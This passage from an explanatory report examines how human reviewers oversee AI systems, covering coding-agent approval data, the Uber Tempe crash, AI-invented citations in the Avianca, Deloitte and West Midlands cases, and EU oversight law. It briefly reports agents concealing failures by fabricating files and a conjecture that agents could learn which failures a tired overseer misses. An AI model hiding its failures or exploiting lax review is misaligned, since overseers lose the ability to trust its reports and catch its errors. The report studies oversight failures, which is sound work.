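| Training on careless approvals makes agents harder to oversee | None directly; Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" | A demonstration in a real product |

The first two claims have at least some direct support, but that support is not wholly independent of the position paper, because Samir Passi is an author of both the paper and the interview study. The third is an extrapolation. The measured loss of skill in colonoscopy has other possible explanations. The essay study found reduced connectivity in the brains of people who wrote with a language model, but this does not show that they could no longer find a fault in a program.

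The fourth claim is a conjecture about incentives, and it is plausible because companies train models on human feedback and people prefer fluent, agreeable answers. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent might learn which failures its overseer is unlikely to notice. They cite a study in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files, but the study does not show that the agents had learned to exploit a tired reviewer.

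The slogan also combines two effects that need different remedies. Fatigue within a session should pass after a night's sleep, so breaks and fewer prompts would help. Sleep would not restore lost skill, so developers would need to practise writing code themselves. Researchers could separate the two effects by planting faults in the work of rested developers when they start using agents and again six months later, with a comparison group that continues to write code by hand.

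Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while with an agent the user must authorise an action within a long plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to form stable habits. They also cite people's own reports of losing focus, which are a reason to investigate but, given Becker's trial, should not count as measurements.

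### From approving each step to intervening when needed

Experienced users may already have adapted by overseeing agents differently rather than less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for people with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the periods from when it starts working until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

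Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, rather than approving every action. In the earlier clinic example, this would be like moving from the doctor's role of reading every draft to the nurse's role of watching the stream.

Other studies of experienced developers support part of this view. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which combined 13 field observations with a survey of 99 people, found that developers planned and supervised their agents' work and gave the agents only a few tasks at a time, although the developers did not always read the code. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers did most of their supervision during planning, to reduce the need for it later. This fits with Claude Code's users rejecting 39 per cent of plans, since correcting a bad plan may prevent dozens of bad actions.

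The interruptions are weaker evidence, because someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. Once she stops approving each action, she will interrupt some that she would previously have refused, even if she is no more vigilant than before. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32 per cent of interruptions, and in 17 per cent they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If these shares apply to experienced users, they supplied context or a correction in about 3 turns out of 100.

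The experienced users were also not typical. The data covered people who had signed up since late September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent hard to control may have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

A person also has to be watching to intervene in time. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work, and the median turn in Claude Code lasts only about 45 seconds. A developer who is reading something else may not learn that a file is being deleted until it is gone. Anthropic found that only 0.8 per cent of the actions it sampled from its wider business, beyond Claude Code, appeared irreversible, so the developer could presumably repair the damage in most cases. Approval beforehand still makes sense for the remaining few, because intervening afterwards would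 not help.

In the same sample, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, which is some reason for concern about difficult work. Claude Code does ask more questions as tasks get harder, and it asks more often than users interrupt it. These questions help when the agent recognises its own uncertainty, but not when it is confidently wrong.

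Counting interruptions can't show whether experienced users oversee agents well. To test that, researchers would have to use a protected environment, plant harmful actions in sessions where the agent acts without asking for approval, and count how many users stop those actions before they cause damage.

### What companies have changed

Some companies have responded by asking people less often. The company in He's study began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans would use a classifier to block risky actions instead of prompting the user. It reported that the classifier stopped far more of the planted commands than the testers had. Anthropic still recommends that people check the agent's actions themselves when it changes important live systems. Using a classifier this way is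 similar to the earlier arrangement in which an automatic check decides which drafts a doctor reads, and it has the same weakness, since nobody looks at what the classifier wrongly lets through.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest a less drastic option, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes at once. A developer would make fewer decisions and see how the actions fit together, though a large batch takes longer to read. They also suggest watching for signs of fatigue, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start to change their behavior to score well on the measure.

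Amazon, by contrast, reportedly requires senior engineers to sign off on junior colleagues' AI-assisted changes, which adds a person to the process. Senior engineers are a reasonable choice of reviewer because of their experience. However, Mitchell and colleagues observe that guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business covers the roles people should play in overseeing AI but not how they behave when they have to oversee it for long periods.

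The rule could also take up a lot of senior engineers' time. Suppose a team has two senior engineers and eight junior ones, and the junior engineers submit changes at the rate He and colleagues measured in April 2026, with nine in ten written with AI. Each senior engineer would have to approve about 160 changes a month, which is seven or eight each working day. At 20 minutes each, the approvals would take about two and a half hours a day. Unless Amazon reduces their other duties to make time for this, some approvals will probably be as quick and silent as many of those in He's logs.

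## Investigations of accidents and published errors

A careless approval usually leaves no trace, but after a death or a public embarrassment, investigators can sometimes work out what each person saw and why nobody stopped the error. Official records make this possible for a fatal crash during a test of a self-driving car, and for a court filing, a consultancy report and a police assessment that each contained facts invented by generative AI.

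### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo driven by Uber's experimental software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but she did not have to approve the car's actions, an arrangement called "human on the loop" rather than "human in the loop".

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had the car's data and video. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

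| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
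| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Starts to steer |

The sensors detected the woman in good time as she walked across the road, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. Uber's engineers had also not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

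Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not if it could only make the collision less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. In an emergency, the car therefore relied on the operator, but it gave her no warning during the delay.

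The driver had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She told investigators that she had been looking at the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction, and her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react.

### Where the investigator draws the boundary

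The explanation of the crash changes as investigators include more of the system.

| What they examine | What went wrong | Evidence that it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | She was not watching the road | An attentive driver could probably have stopped or slowed the car |
| The operator and the car | The software left emergencies to her, with Volvo's braking switched off | In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to under 10 mph in the others |
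| Uber's test programme | One operator per car, rare checks of the video, no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager | Uber already had a camera pointing at the operator |
| State regulation | Arizona did not review companies' safety plans before they tested | NTSB recommended that it require a plan for inattentive operators |

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet. This change let Uber run more cars, but the NTSB concluded that it removed a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do. A second person might also have discouraged the operator from watching television.

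All four rows of the table can be true at once. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. An investigator with the same data who wanted to know what Uber should change could reasonably have put its safety management first. Macrae's SOTEC framework, which he built from reports on this crash, gives organisational causes much more prominence than the NTSB did.

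The causal link also gets weaker as investigators look further from the accident itself. A driver with her eyes on the road would almost certainly have had a better chance of stopping, but nobody can show that a safety manager would have kept the second operator or restored the emergency braking. The evidence from Volvo's simulations falls somewhere in between, because they assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

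The operator had driven this loop 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She chose to stream a show, which goes beyond monitoring too little, but many uneventful trips had probably made that choice feel safe.

### Court decisions that did not exist

In 2022, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had injured his knee. The airline replied that he had sued too late. His lawyers' response, filed in New York in March 2023, relied on several court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Judge Kevin Castel described how this happened in his June 2023 ruling, *Mata v. Avianca*.

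| Who could have caught the error | What they saw | Why they did or did not catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer who wrote the brief | ChatGPT's summaries and extracts | He did not know that ChatGPT could invent cases, and when he couldn't find one, he supposed it was unpublished or hard to get |
| The colleague who signed it | The finished brief | He read for style, trusted the author and looked up none of the cases |
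| The airline's lawyers | The same brief | They searched for the cases, could not find them and told the court |

The first lawyer had evidence of the error when his search failed, but he explained it away. He also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, but its confirmation was worthless because ChatGPT was the source of the mistake. The airline's lawyers did better partly because they had a reason to want the cases to be wrong.

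When the court asked for copies of the decisions, Mata's lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had generated. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper. He based the penalty on bad faith, including the lawyers' decision to stand by the cases after others had questioned them.

The ruling got wide publicity, but the problem continued. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of cases in which courts have dealt with AI-invented material. It had more than 500 entries by November 2025 and has grown since. Some of the cases involve filings by people without a lawyer, who may have had nobody to check their work.

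### Deloitte's footnotes

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review its software and rules for penalising benefit claimants who do not meet their obligations. The department agreed that Deloitte could use generative AI to analyse computer code. In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) said that its staff had also used AI at the end of the project for two seemingly clerical tasks, completing and formatting the citations and shortening a summary of a court case.

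The report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and articles that did not exist. One of these books appeared on five pages. Fortune (2025) reports that the document also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, and that Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, alerted the press. A journalist contacted the department on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report.

| Who could have caught the error | What they saw | Why they did or did not catch it |
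|---|---|---|
| The staff who used the AI tools | The source list and the AI's completed citations | Deloitte wrote that its review had corrected some errors but missed others |
| Deloitte's managers | The report before it went to the client | Deloitte later admitted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes |
| The department | A report of more than 200 pages from a firm it had hired to provide assurance | Nobody had told it that AI had completed the citations |
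| Academics in the field | References to work they knew or had written | They recognised that some of the titles were wrong |

Deloitte's accounts are hard to reconcile. In the September letter, it wrote that staff had been trained to check AI output against the sources and had reviewed this output "in accordance with" that training and company policy. In October 2025, Deloitte's chief executive apologised for the failure to follow proper review processes. To prevent a repeat, Deloitte needs a better method if staff compared every citation with its source and still missed the errors, or needs to ensure staff follow the existing method if they only skimmed the list.

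The task also made the risk easy to overlook. Formatting a reference sounds like a matter of punctuation, but a tool asked to *complete* one may invent a missing title or page number. A reviewer who thinks of the job as formatting will check the punctuation rather than whether the details are real.

In correspondence it later released, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) disputed Deloitte's claim that it had told the department what caused the errors. The department also demanded repayment of the final instalment, A$97,587. *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (Australian Greens, 2025) reports that officials confirmed the refund at a Senate hearing, and puts the whole contract at A$440,000. Deloitte corrected the report in September and maintained that the errors did not affect its findings. That may be true, since much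 of the work concerned computer code, but Deloitte was assessing its own report.

### A football match that never took place

In November 2025, Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. On 16 October, after briefings by West Midlands Police, the city council's safety advisory group recommended that Maccabi's supporters get no tickets. This caused an outcry, and the group's chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing for a review on 24 October.

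The police report stated that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham in November 2023, but no such match took place. The chief inspector of constabulary interviewed officers, watched recordings of the meetings and wrote to the Home Secretary about the case. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, reports that one interviewee traced the match to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI tool, and called it "an AI hallucination".

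| Who could have caught the error | What they saw | Why they did not catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever ran the search | Copilot's answer | They apparently did not confirm the match elsewhere |
| The commander who prepared the report | One more item about Maccabi's supporters | Cooke found that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment |
| The force's intelligence staff | Only some of the material | Part of it bypassed them, and the intelligence commander had no role in preparing the report |
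| The council's advisory group | A finished police report | It relied on the police to have checked their intelligence |

The invented match, which got most of the publicity, was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed. The police wrote that 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed for an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200. The police also wrote that Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into a river. The Dutch police described a single incident, in which somebody threw a Maccabi supporter into a canal.

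Cooke attributes only one of the eight errors, the West Ham match, to AI. The police made no recording of their main conversation with the Dutch, and the officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. Banning Copilot would probably not have prevented the other seven errors, but a routine check by the intelligence staff might have caught several of them as well as the match.

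The match also cannot explain the original recommendation. Cooke found that the briefings given to the advisory group before its decision on 16 October did not contain this error, though he thought the commanders had inaccurate information in mind. It mattered more to the second meeting and to whether anyone could trust the police's evidence.

The chief constable told inspectors and a parliamentary committee that the force had not used AI for the report. According to Sky Sports, he later wrote to the committee that the error had come from Copilot, not from a Google search as he and a colleague had said. Officers cannot treat a statement as AI output unless someone has marked it as such, and the force's leaders either did not know how their own evidence had been produced or did not find out in time.

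### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person nearest to an automated system's failure takes the blame despite having had little control over the system's behaviour. Just as the front of a car crumples in a collision to protect the people inside, blaming this person protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples included the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic.

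Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for the Tempe crash, and charged the operator with negligent homicide the next year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had not designed the software, switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking or decided that she should work alone. But she did control whether she watched the road, and the NTSB thought that if she had, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its impact.

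Safety specialists sometimes use a "substitution test", which asks whether a comparable person in the same position would probably have done the same. Most people would let their attention drift on the 74th trip around a loop. Fewer would stream a television show, though Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year, even though it rarely checked. It therefore seems fair to give the operator some of the blame but not all of it, because Uber relied on her as the last safeguard and did little to make sure she was doing that job.

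Blaming the individuals is much easier to defend in Mata's case. His lawyers had plenty of time, could have looked for the decisions in a law library, and had a professional duty to know what they were citing. The other side also gave them a clear warning. A careful and honest lawyer in their place would have found the error and admitted it. The judge fined the colleague who signed the filing and the firm, as well as the lawyer who had typed the question.

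In the other two cases, senior leaders took the blame rather than the person who had used the AI. Deloitte's chief executive accepted responsibility on behalf of the firm, which lost just over a fifth of its fee. In the West Midlands, the Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in the chief constable, as UnHerd (2026) reported, and he left his post within days. He was responsible for the force's checks and had given Parliament wrong information about them, though he had not run the search himself.

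Elish's idea is therefore more useful as a warning than as a prediction. Companies can be tempted to blame the operator, especially one who was tired or distracted. Whether that blame is misplaced depends on the time, information and authority the operator had. A hospital that gives a doctor 75 seconds to check each draft, then disciplines her for missing an error, would be using her as a moral crumple zone. Discipline would be easier to justify if she had ten minutes and the patient's record open, and signed without reading.

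### Errors without a denominator

Case reports are useful for finding out how a check failed. They have shown a lawyer explaining away a failed search, facts being invented during a formatting task, and an intelligence unit seeing only part of the intelligence. One well-documented case proves that such a failure can happen and often suggests a fix.

Investigations of accidents and published errors cannot show how often people miss an AI's errors. If a lawyer finds a court decision that an AI invented and deletes it before filing, the judge never hears about it. The number of published errors can rise even while checking improves.

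| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Court filings written with AI | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Filings with an invented citation (2%) | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Share that lawyers catch | 90% | 95% |
| Invented citations that reach a court | 200 | 300 |
| Cases that somebody notices and records (half) | 100 | 150 |

The database would grow half as fast again in the second year, although lawyers had halved the share of errors they missed.

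Published errors are also an unrepresentative sample. Anyone with a library catalogue can show that a cited book does not exist, but it takes an expert to notice that a report misrepresents a real one. The journalist who wrote to the Australian department raised both problems, but the headlines were about the nonexistent books. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were at the time.

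Uber's records had the same gap. Managers spot-checked the videos of operators but kept a record only when they found an infraction, so Uber could not say how often they had looked. Eighteen violations would have been alarming in 50 checks but might have been reassuring in 50,000. The Australian Department of Finance seems to have recognised the problem in Deloitte's case. According to a press article reposted by Media Dragon (2025), the department asked Deloitte how it knew that similar errors did not "remain undetected elsewhere". A convincing answer would require checking a random sample of Deloitte's other reports.

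### What aviation collects

Aviation has collected this kind of missing information for decades. United had already warned its own pilots about the hazard that caused a TWA crash in 1974. The crash prompted the US government to set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System two years later. Pilots, controllers and mechanics use it to report mistakes and near misses, including those they caught in time. NASA runs the system, so reports do not go straight to the regulator that could punish the sender. NASA removes names, and someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

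These reports are voluntary, so they do not give rates either. For rates, aviation uses other sources. Airlines and governments count flights and hours flown, and many airlines also analyse routine flight data, which can reveal an unstable landing approach even if the crew never reports it. In a Line Operations Safety Audit, trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record the crew's errors and whether anyone caught them. Crews may be more careful when observed, but these audits come much closer to measuring how often errors are caught than any collection of accidents can.

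AI has little that corresponds to the incident reporting system that NASA runs for aviation. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database draw largely on news reports, which seldom cover errors that a reviewer caught. They also do not count how often people used a system without trouble. A doctor or lawyer who wants to report her own near miss with AI usually has nowhere similar to send it, and may fear that her employer will hold it against her.

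A hospital could build its own small version, since its drafting software already counts the drafts. Suppose that doctors sign 10,000 drafts and use a confidential button to report 300 errors they caught. A pharmacist then checks 500 of the signed drafts at random and finds five that still contain one of the AI system's errors. This suggests that doctors missed about 100 errors and caught 75 per cent. With only five errors in the sample, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56 to 90 per cent, and it would be higher if doctors did not report everything they caught.

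## Legal duties of human oversight and the evidence on their effect

Lawmakers rely on human reviewers to protect the public, but few organisations know how often their reviewers catch an AI system's errors. The European Union's AI Act has some of the most detailed rules on human oversight. It places separate duties on *providers*, which develop an AI system and put it on the market, and *deployers*, which use it. The oversight duties cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or help an authority decide who gets benefits.

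### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 is mostly about design. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
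- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

If a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

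The law mentions automation bias, which is unusual for a finding from psychology, but awareness of the bias is a weak safeguard. The students in Skitka's experiment knew that their aid could fail and still followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. A provider might try to comply by putting a warning on the screen, but the experiments give more support to letting people experience the system's failures in training.

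The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that firms often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person has been trained or can overrule the system.

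Neither article applies yet. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two new dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
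| Systems in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers attributed the delay to the late arrival of both the technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system that is on the market before the duties start to apply to it will be exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though public authorities' systems have a separate rule. Providers that follow the standards will be presumed to comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Until the standards appear, there is no agreed test of whether people can oversee a system "effectively".

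### Older rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

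Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, organisations have an incentive to add a person who approves everything. European regulators say in their guidance that a token gesture is not enough and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score.

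A 2020 Washington State law on government use of facial recognition required agencies to subject decisions with legal effects to "meaningful human review". The law defined this as review by trained people with the authority to alter the decision, so a reviewer could meet the definition without ever catching an error.

### Green's argument against oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies, including Article 22 and Washington's rule. Its argument has four steps.

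1. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some demand meaningful review, but all of them need a person who can tell good output from bad.
2. The evidence suggests that people mostly cannot do this.
3. A promise of oversight therefore makes faulty tools look safe, and agencies adopt tools that they might otherwise have had to reject.
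4. When a tool does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who approved its output.

The experiments support a weaker version of the second step. Reviewers miss many errors but also catch some. Chanda's physicians kept their own right answer in about two thirds of the cases where the AI system was wrong. If an agency is going to use a tool anyway, a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of its errors is better than no reviewer, as long as she rarely changes correct outputs. Green could answer that without the promise of review the agency might not have used the tool. So the dispute is largely about what agencies would do without that promise, and the evidence on this is individual cases, with no good comparison.

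One such case is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025*, the system's providers assumed that oncologists would catch its mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge its recommendations.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should justify using it and provide empirical evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. A benefits agency, for example, might have its officers review drafts with known errors, compare their results with those of officers working unaided, and publish both.

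Green's proposal may be hard to carry out. Officers may rely on a system more after six months than they did in the test, so the agency would have to repeat the test. A local council may lack the expertise to judge the evidence, and a language model that changes several times a year could need approval each time. Johann Laux, whose work the EDPS summarises, would keep human overseers but build distrust of them into institutions. His principles include rotating overseers, involving more than one person, letting people challenge decisions in court and publishing tests of how well oversight works. These principles are compatible with most of Green's proposal.

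Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. A claimant may want to explain her circumstances to a person who can listen and must answer for the decision. Oversight can serve this purpose even if officers catch few errors, but not if they approve drafts without reading them.

### What a benefits officer would need

Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that human oversight is effective only if the overseer has the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, self-control and fitting intentions. Self-control here means being able to act on one's own judgement, which exhaustion or distraction can prevent. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) calls this condition "agency" and puts more weight on whether the overseer feels free to overrule the system.

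Suppose a benefits officer reviews 40 AI-drafted decisions a day. One draft would stop a woman's disability benefit because she missed a medical assessment. A letter in her file shows she was in hospital that day.

| Condition | What the officer has on paper | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | A button to reject the draft | Her manager has to approve every rejection, and seldom does |
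| Access to the facts | The draft and its reasons | The draft does not mention the hospital letter |
| Self-control | Freedom to take her time | This is the 38th draft of the day, and she is exhausted |
| Fitting intentions | An instruction to decide fairly | Her appraisal depends on how many cases she closes |

Each condition is necessary, so the woman could lose her benefit if any one fails. If each held in 90 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 66 per cent. Even when all four hold, the officer could misread the letter.

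Public authorities have failed to meet several of these conditions. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

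The EDPS uses Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, as an example of unfitting intentions. Staff issued debt notices to welfare recipients without proper review because managers had set volume targets. But the scheme also calculated many debts by averaging a person's yearly income across fortnights, a method the government later conceded had no sound legal basis. Even conscientious officers who followed this method would have demanded money that people did not owe. This supports Green's view that an agency should justify the tool before discussing who will supervise it.

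Overseers' intentions also depend on their employer. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce discrimination, and others from a system not designed to do so. Participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

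### "Meaningful" and "effective"

The EDPS defines *meaningful* oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, rather than a formality. It defines *effective* oversight as oversight that has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for instance by preventing harm or making decisions fairer.

The definitions overlap because both require an improvement, but the first focuses more on what the overseer does and the second on what happens to the people affected. An officer who reads every file and corrects a tenth of the drafts seems to provide meaningful oversight. But if the people whose drafts she corrected would have won on appeal anyway, her effect on outcomes is much smaller.

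Both definitions are stricter than Washington's, which concerns the reviewer's training and authority. They are closer to the two tests of successful oversight, because an agency can show an improvement only by comparing decisions made with and without the reviewer. But the EDPS states that its report is not a legal interpretation, so neither definition binds a court.

The EDPS also recommends regular external audits of how much people rely on a system. One audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed the system's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. Like the approval rate for coding agents, this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the recommendations were wrong.

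### Whether checking an analysis means redoing it

Some critics think that better working conditions would not be enough. In a preprint about policing, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that human review of general-purpose AI is often incoherent. They contrast it with review of narrow AI, such as a program that scores how well two faces match. An officer who reviews that score does a different job from the program, because she brings in facts about the case that it does not have.

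A language model that summarises a case file does the analyst's work. To find an error in the summary, the reviewer has to know the right analysis or work it out. Relins and Birks argue that if she can do this, the summary is redundant, and that if she cannot, verifying it means repeating the work the police bought the system to do. An organisation therefore cannot have both the full time savings and a fully careful review.

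Radiologists and pathologists also followed wrong advice from classifiers, so the contrast with narrow AI is overstated. A second analysis can also improve accuracy, since the physicians in Everett's study did better once they had both their own answer and the AI system's. Producing both takes extra time, though, so these findings don't refute the argument about productivity.

The better objection is that checking a draft can take much less work than producing it. A police analyst could have found out in minutes that Maccabi Tel Aviv had never played West Ham, without redoing the whole assessment. If a draft quotes a sentence from a witness statement and links to it, an analyst can compare the two in seconds. Programmers can check generated code by running tests.

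Such checks catch only some problems. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study in which code that passed its automatic tests was often still unfit for use. A link to a quoted statement also cannot show the reviewer that another witness contradicted it.

The benefits officer's day shows how much of the argument still holds. Suppose she takes 40 minutes to decide a case unaided, 25 to read the file and 15 to write the decision.

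| Method | Time per decision | Can she find the hospital letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the file and writes the decision | 40 min | Yes |
| Reads the file, then checks the draft | 30 min | Yes |
| Checks only the passages that the draft quotes | 8 min | No |

The draft can safely save her some of the writing time, but if she cuts the reading too, she loses the chance to find what the draft left out. At 40 drafts in an eight-hour day, she has 12 minutes for each, so her employer has in effect chosen the third method. Relins and Birks are right about tasks that are mostly reading and weighing evidence. Their argument is less convincing for tasks where the writing takes longest or each claim is easy to look up.

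Relins and Birks recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed ways to evaluate it for particular policing tasks. They argue against an exception for low-stakes uses because a routine incident summary becomes important once a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child is at risk.

Approving a finished text is only one way to involve a person. *Formalising human-in-the-loop* uses computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute, to distinguish three arrangements. The person may only monitor the system, act once at the end, or exchange information with the system repeatedly. With repeated exchange, the benefits system could ask the officer whether the woman had a good reason for missing her assessment before it drafted anything. The paper argues that British and EU legal frameworks concentrate on arrangements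 that may not achieve what lawmakers want.

### The people around the reviewer

Article 14 concerns the relationship between one overseer and one system. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships among people. Professionals develop their judgement by working with colleagues, so an officer who asks an AI system instead may gradually become a worse overseer. Banks also wants professionals to work with the developers and the people the decisions affect.

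Spatola argues that productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it rational for officials to rely on a system, because questioning it takes time and loses them goodwill. The Polish advisers whose managers discouraged overrides are an example.

Banks's essay contains no measurements of oversight. Its main evidence about AI is a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them. That makes it plausible that officers would consult colleagues less, but does not show that they do. An agency could test this by introducing the system in some offices before others and recording how often officers discuss difficult cases and how many planted errors they find.

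### Who is liable when the check fails

The AI Act sets duties in advance, but a person harmed will often have to sue for negligence. American courts sometimes use a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. Under it, a defendant is negligent if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss.

Suppose a hospital could pay a second reader $4 to check each AI-drafted letter. Without her, one letter in 2,000 causes harm worth $20,000, an expected loss of $10 per letter. The hospital is negligent not to employ her if she would prevent half of that harm, saving $5 per letter, but not if she would prevent only 30 per cent, saving $3. A court would therefore need some estimate of how many errors she would catch to apply the formula properly.

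Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that the burden of precaution, *B*, approaches infinity when an AI system detects tumours that no doctor can see, because the doctor cannot verify the finding. That seems too strong, since she could order a biopsy or a second scan, and a court can estimate the cost of either. Htin's broader worry is more persuasive. If the law requires a task that people cannot reliably do, the reviewer becomes a "liability sponge" who absorbs blame for the system's design, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

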